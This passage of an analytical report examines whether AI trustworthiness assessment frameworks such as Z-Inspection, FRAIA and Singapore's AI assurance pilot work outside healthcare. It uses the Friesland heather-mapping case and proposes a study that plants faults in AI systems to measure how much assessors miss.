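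- Better decisions: the owner or regulator decides better with the assessment than without it.

Whether assessors can complete an assessment in a new sector is the easiest test for a framework to pass and the least informative, because they can finish without the expertise to notice serious flaws. For example, a panel of cardiologists could complete an assessment of a flood-warning system without noticing that its training data contained no floods.

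### The heather fields

The heather map was the only one of Vetter and colleagues' five cases outside healthcare. *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024) describes it in full. The Dutch province of Friesland is legally required to monitor biodiversity in its nature reserves. Ecologists map the heath by hand only once every 10 to 12 years, but grasses that thrive on nitrogen pollution now spread over it two to four times as fast as in the 1950s. The province hired a company to build an AI system to detect two of these grasses in satellite images.

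The assessment ran from May 2022 to January 2023. After training in the European guidelines, the panel split into three groups covering technology, ecology, and ethics and fundamental rights. The company supplied technical information but was not on the panel. Of the report's 24 authors, three work for the province and five for the Rijks ICT Gilde, an IT unit of the Dutch interior ministry that took part in the pilot. No author is listed as a farmer or landowner, although the panel worried that farmers could lose income if officials used the maps to justify stricter rules.

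The panel combined Z-Inspection with the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), a questionnaire that Utrecht University developed for the Dutch government. FRAIA's part on rights has seven steps, from identifying the affected rights to deciding whether the system's aims justify the harm. The panel used the questions from only two steps, to avoid duplicating its other work. One step has a four-level scale of seriousness, which the panel found too complex and replaced with suggestions for reducing each risk. The panel also asked which rights the system might advance, since the system's main purpose was to protect the environment. The pilot therefore passes the completion test for Z-Inspection, but can't show whether the full FRAIA would work for such a system.

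The three groups recorded 17 issues:

| Group | Main problems | Main advice |
|---|---|---|
| Technology (3 issues) | The province has not settled how it will use the model, ecologists label the training data inconsistently, and nobody has shown that the model works in new areas | Test it in other places and years, and define how to measure its performance |
| Ecology (5 issues) | The model misses some grass and tracks only two species, field staff distrust it, and it is unclear how officials will use the maps | Track its accuracy over several years, keep some fieldwork and involve the people whom decisions would affect |
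| Ethics and rights (9 issues) | Officials may be unable to explain policies based on the maps, the policies could be unfair to farmers, and it is unclear who answers for the results | Do not use the maps for decisions about individuals, such as permits |

Many of these problems are specific to this kind of system, which is good evidence of relevance. For example, the technology group noticed that the developers had divided the land so finely that neighbouring areas ended up in both the training and the test data, which could make the model look more accurate than it is. The groups also used one another's evidence. Once the technology group had established that each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres, the panel could largely rule out harm to privacy.

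FRAIA fitted the case less well. It treats a healthy environment as a right that people have, so damage to wildlife counts only if it affects people. The panel had to use the broader ethical questions to consider other species and future generations.

The mapping step had the same weakness as in the COVID-19 case. The technology and ecology groups both worried about how the province would use the results, but the technology group mapped this concern to robustness and transparency, while the ecology group mapped it to transparency, accountability, well-being and fairness.

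#### Was the map more accurate than the ecologists?

The panel was less careful with the accuracy figures. The ecology group concluded that the AI system, at about 70–90% accuracy, outperformed the hand-drawn maps, at about 60–70%. The system's figure came from the company that built it, and the maps' figure came from what the field team's leaders had said. The province required more than 80%, which is in the middle of the company's range. Interoperable Europe later reported the result as 80% against 65%. These are exactly the midpoints of the two ranges, so they are probably not new measurements.

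The comparison is also logically flawed because the developers scored the model by how often it agreed with the ecologists' maps, so mistakes in the maps affect the score. Suppose the maps are right about 65% of places and the model agrees with them about 80%. If there are only two possible answers, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 45%, if the model is wrong wherever they disagree, to 85%, if the maps are wrong wherever they disagree.

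The scoring rule makes this worse. The developers counted the model and the ecologist as agreeing if their estimates of grass cover were both below 50% or both above it. But one of the model's six grades runs from 40% to 70%, so it is unclear whether that grade counts as below or above. The technology group warned that the evidence provides little information about half-overgrown heath, where a warden might most want help.

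The panel also did not resolve a disagreement about values. The system tends to miss grass and rarely reports grass that isn't there. The ecology group considered this the better error because it avoids sending people and money to the wrong places. The ethics group warned that missed grass could lead to too little protection and the loss of vulnerable plants. Both views are reasonable, and the province has to decide how many wasted visits it would accept to save a patch of heath.

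#### What the province did

The province acted on at least four technical recommendations. It wrote a model card (a short document describing how the model works and how well it performs), defined its performance metrics, and began to report the model's performance outside its training areas and in other years. Boonstra and colleagues do not give the results of these measurements.

In 2024, policymakers were not using the system, partly because it was an innovation project and partly because of the panel's concerns. Interoperable Europe lists it as "in development". With so little reliable evidence behind the system, holding it back seems better than using it, but the province might have done so even without the panel's concerns. The panel also couldn't say whether the system was worth the money. The ecologists' fieldwork costs about €10 million, but it probably covers much more than two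 grasses.

The participants were positive. The Rijks ICT Gilde called the result "a best practice" for the whole Dutch government. The province found the assessment useful but intensive and time-consuming, and wanted guidelines on when to use it. It suggested a full Z-Inspection for complex, high-risk systems and FRAIA alone for some others. The heather map might not have qualified for a full Z-Inspection under that rule, since it normally falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category.

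Some of the difficulties would probably arise in any sector. Scientists and policymakers used different jargon, and some panel members struggled to discuss law and ethics in English. The panel was tempted to assess the government's nitrogen policy as well as the AI system, so it needed someone to keep it to the agreed scope.

### Later use in public administration

Interoperable Europe's article on Z-Inspection for public administrations describes only one case, the heather map. In Korea, *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* added the country's AI Basic Act to the process when assessing the diabetes tool. This shows that a panel can adapt the process to another legal system, but the sector was still healthcare.

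FRAIA has been used more widely, with Dutch public bodies applying it to 15 of their algorithms between autumn 2023 and spring 2024. Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) collected the lessons in *FRAIA in action*. They work for Utrecht University, which developed the tool, and for the Rijks ICT Gilde. The Government of the Netherlands' web page about the report, also titled *FRAIA in action* (2024), describes participants as "always positively surprised" by the process and its outcome.

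This is weak evidence of relevance, because people can enjoy a discussion that misses the main problem. Privacy Web's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten* reports more mixed feedback. Participants valued hearing legal, ethical and technical views together, but some found the process time-consuming and some of the questions less relevant. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* covers the same 15 projects and was written by people who facilitated them. It adds the scrutiny of peer review but no new cases.

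Australia tried a similar tool across a wide range of public bodies. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, staff from 21 government agencies tested its draft AI impact assessment between September and November 2024. All of them had volunteered, so agencies with less time or interest might have found the tool harder to complete.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

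Singapore's pilot covered many more sectors, with applications from ten industries, including banking, healthcare and technology. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched it in February 2025 and published the findings in May. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

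The foundation set some ground rules and left the choice of tests to the participants, rather than giving the firms one fixed framework to apply everywhere. An outside organisation had to test the whole application, not just the underlying model, and the application had to be in use or intended for use. The pilot covered only technical tests, so it can't show whether methods for judging staff training or accountability transfer between sectors.

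Sixteen of the applications were live, seven of them in beta or available only to a limited group. Twelve served an organisation's staff and five served outsiders. Most deployers wanted to test accuracy and robustness, compliance with rules for their particular use, and whether the application produced harmful content.

Most testers built test data for the particular application, and many added red teaming or simulated unusual situations. People or language models then graded the answers. Testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications that outsiders would use. The AI Verify Foundation concluded that no one has the right test data ready, and that people and AI systems both have to help create realistic and difficult cases.

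#### A hospital and a software company

Two of the pairings help explain why a ready-made benchmark is often a poor fit. SoftServe tested a tool that summarises medical reports for Changi General Hospital, and Parasoft tested an assistant at the technology company NCS that refactors code (reorganises it without changing what it does).

A code-refactoring tool and a medical summarization tool should both preserve what matters in the original, but an assessor would need different evidence for each. A tester can run the original and refactored code on the same inputs and compare the results automatically. For a medical summary, someone with clinical knowledge has to decide whether a missing detail matters.

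A good benchmark score could also mislead the hospital. Suppose a tool keeps 99% of the important facts, and each report contains 20 of them. If the omissions are independent, about 18% of the summaries will lack at least one important fact (1 − 0.99²⁰). This might be acceptable if the doctor always reads the full report too, but not if the summary replaces it, and a general benchmark for summaries doesn't measure how the doctor uses them.

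According to TechNode Global, Singapore's authorities similarly found that the risks often depend on the industry, use, culture, language and organisation. They recommended involving subject experts throughout an application's life.

Some of the work carries over between sectors. The testing firm AIDX worked on a health assistant, a customer-service chatbot for public bodies and utilities, and a tool for searching company data. A firm can presumably reuse its software and its experience of checking language-model judges, but it needs new cases and experts for each application. Horizontal standards and sector profiles divide the work in much the same way.

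#### Would two testers agree?

In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the pilot's participants ask for standards that would produce consistent results, summarised as "same system, two testers = same outcome". Two of the 17 applications had two testing firms each, which could have provided a first comparison. But the pilot was designed to inform standards, build a market for assurance and improve testing software, not to measure agreement between testers.

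Participants also asked for accreditation of testing firms. Miguel Fernandes of Resaro, one of the firms, argued that it could help ensure consistency and a common standard of assessment. Accreditation might also help Resaro win business, but the argument is sensible. Accreditation alone would not be enough, because two competent firms can still choose different test cases and scoring rules. The common metrics that participants requested would address that problem more directly.

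The foundation first responded with a draft "starter kit" of voluntary guidelines on testing for four risks: invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. These risks apply in most sectors, so each sector could use the kit as a common core and add its own tests.

A permanent successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). It continues to match deployers with testers, who start from the kit when they decide what to test. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists published case studies in fields including recruitment, healthcare, education, legal services and finance. These add to the evidence on whether tests can be completed in new sectors, but finding out whether testers agree would require a second firm to test the same application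 without seeing the first firm's results.

### THEMIS 5.0

THEMIS 5.0, a research project with EU and UK funding, is developing tools for assessing trustworthiness through pilots in healthcare, ports and journalism. Ruston McAleer and Borotis, writing in the magazine ERCIM News, describe what people in each sector wanted from an assessment:

| | Performance | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | High overall accuracy | Separating real medical differences between patients from bias in the model |
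| Port operators | Stable results when conditions change | No preferential treatment of certain ships or companies |
| Journalists | Similar accuracy in different languages | No bias that distorts studies of misinformation and online behaviour |

The port example shows most clearly why relevance should be tested separately. An assessor using a hospital's fairness checklist might compare results by age, sex and ethnicity but never check whether the system lets one shipping company's vessels dock first.

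The project responds by adapting the assessment to the user. Its Persona Analyser identifies which properties a user cares about most. A Fairness Evaluator, still in development, is meant to explain differences between groups in words, including whether they come from the data, the model or the context. A third tool, Spyderisk, models how risks arise when an AI model, its data and its surroundings interact.

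Adapting an assessment to users' priorities could make it more relevant, but could also hide problems that users don't care about. A port operator who benefits from a biased schedule may not rank fairness highly. Ruston McAleer and Borotis report what users asked for and which tools the project is building, which is useful for designing an assessment in a new sector. They report no results on whether the tools found more problems or improved decisions in the three pilots.

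### Weaknesses in the evidence

In nearly all these projects, the people who developed or ran the framework also reported how well it worked. They know the framework best, and Boonstra and colleagues are open about many of the difficulties they had. But people who evaluate their own framework also choose what to measure, and they have reasons to see a long project as worthwhile. The Carnegie Mellon trials had the same limitation.

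The cases are also few and were not chosen at random. The province of Friesland wanted an assessment, the Australian agencies volunteered, and Singapore's rules excluded applications that were only proofs of concept. We again learn little about reluctant owners from willing ones, and applications that never reached deployment might have had different faults. The results may therefore be too optimistic about both completion and relevance.

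A more basic problem is that writers often treat a completed assessment as a successful one. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* supports Z-Inspection partly because it "has already been tested and deployed in several use cases". The heather pilot's entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the results as "useful for the entire government", although they come from one province's prototype.

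Vetter and colleagues base their confidence about other sectors partly on having been "successful" in environmental monitoring, but in the same article they describe the pilot with the Dutch government as work in progress. They submitted the article in early January 2023, the month the pilot ended. They could reasonably say that the process was workable, but it was too early to know whether it had improved any decisions.

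The heather panel found 17 issues, but even a long list of sensible findings doesn't show how many issues an assessment missed. Finding 17 would be an excellent result if the system had 20 issues, but if it had 60, the panel missed most of them. To measure how much an assessment misses, researchers need to try it on systems whose faults they already know.

### A stronger study

A better study would have several independent teams assess the same set of AI systems, all with known faults, from two sectors. The organisers could take three systems from healthcare and three from environmental monitoring. With only one from each sector, a difference in the results might come from the particular systems and not from their sectors.

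The organisers would plant ten faults in a copy of each system and keep the list secret. Some faults could be technical, such as test images that also appear in the training data. Others could be in the documents or the workflow, such as a shutdown procedure that depends on someone who has left. Experts from each sector should check beforehand that the two sets of faults are about equally hard to find.

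Twelve teams would each assess one system from each sector, so each system would be examined by four teams. Two would use the framework and two their normal methods, with the same time, access and sector experts. Without this comparison, the framework could get credit for finding problems that any capable team would have found. Half of the teams should start with healthcare and half with environmental monitoring, so that practice does not improve results more in one sector than in the other.

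| Test | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Completion | The hours and money each team spends, and the steps it skips or changes |
| Relevance | The share of planted faults it finds, and how many of its other findings outside referees reject |
| Agreement | How often two teams using the framework reach the same finding about the same system |
| Better decisions | Whether officials who read only the team's report make the choice that experts who know the faults consider right |

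Some of the systems should contain only minor planted faults, so that the right decision is to approve them. Otherwise, a team that always recommended rejection would get a perfect score for decisions.

The organisers would also need reliable reference answers. Boonstra and colleagues suggest mapping the heather twice, with one ecologist working without the AI system's output and another checking that output against satellite images and the ground. The study could add a third ecologist, also working without the output, to measure how often ecologists disagree with each other. Otherwise, ordinary disagreement between people could be counted as the model's error.

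Even this study would detect only large differences between sectors. In each sector, two teams would use the framework to look for ten planted faults in each of three systems, which gives 60 chances to find a fault. Suppose they found 70% of the faults in healthcare and 45% in environmental monitoring. If results within one assessment have a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error on that 25-point gap would be about 24 points. The study would also require 24 assessments, and the heather assessment took about nine months, so it would probably have to use a shorter process or smaller systems.

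Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Comparing the findings of two independent teams can give a rough estimate of how many natural faults an assessment misses, and many more projects could afford this. Suppose one team finds 12 real faults, the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second team found half of the faults the first team had found, so its 10 may be about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four. But both teams are likely to find the most obvious faults, so the number left is probably higher.
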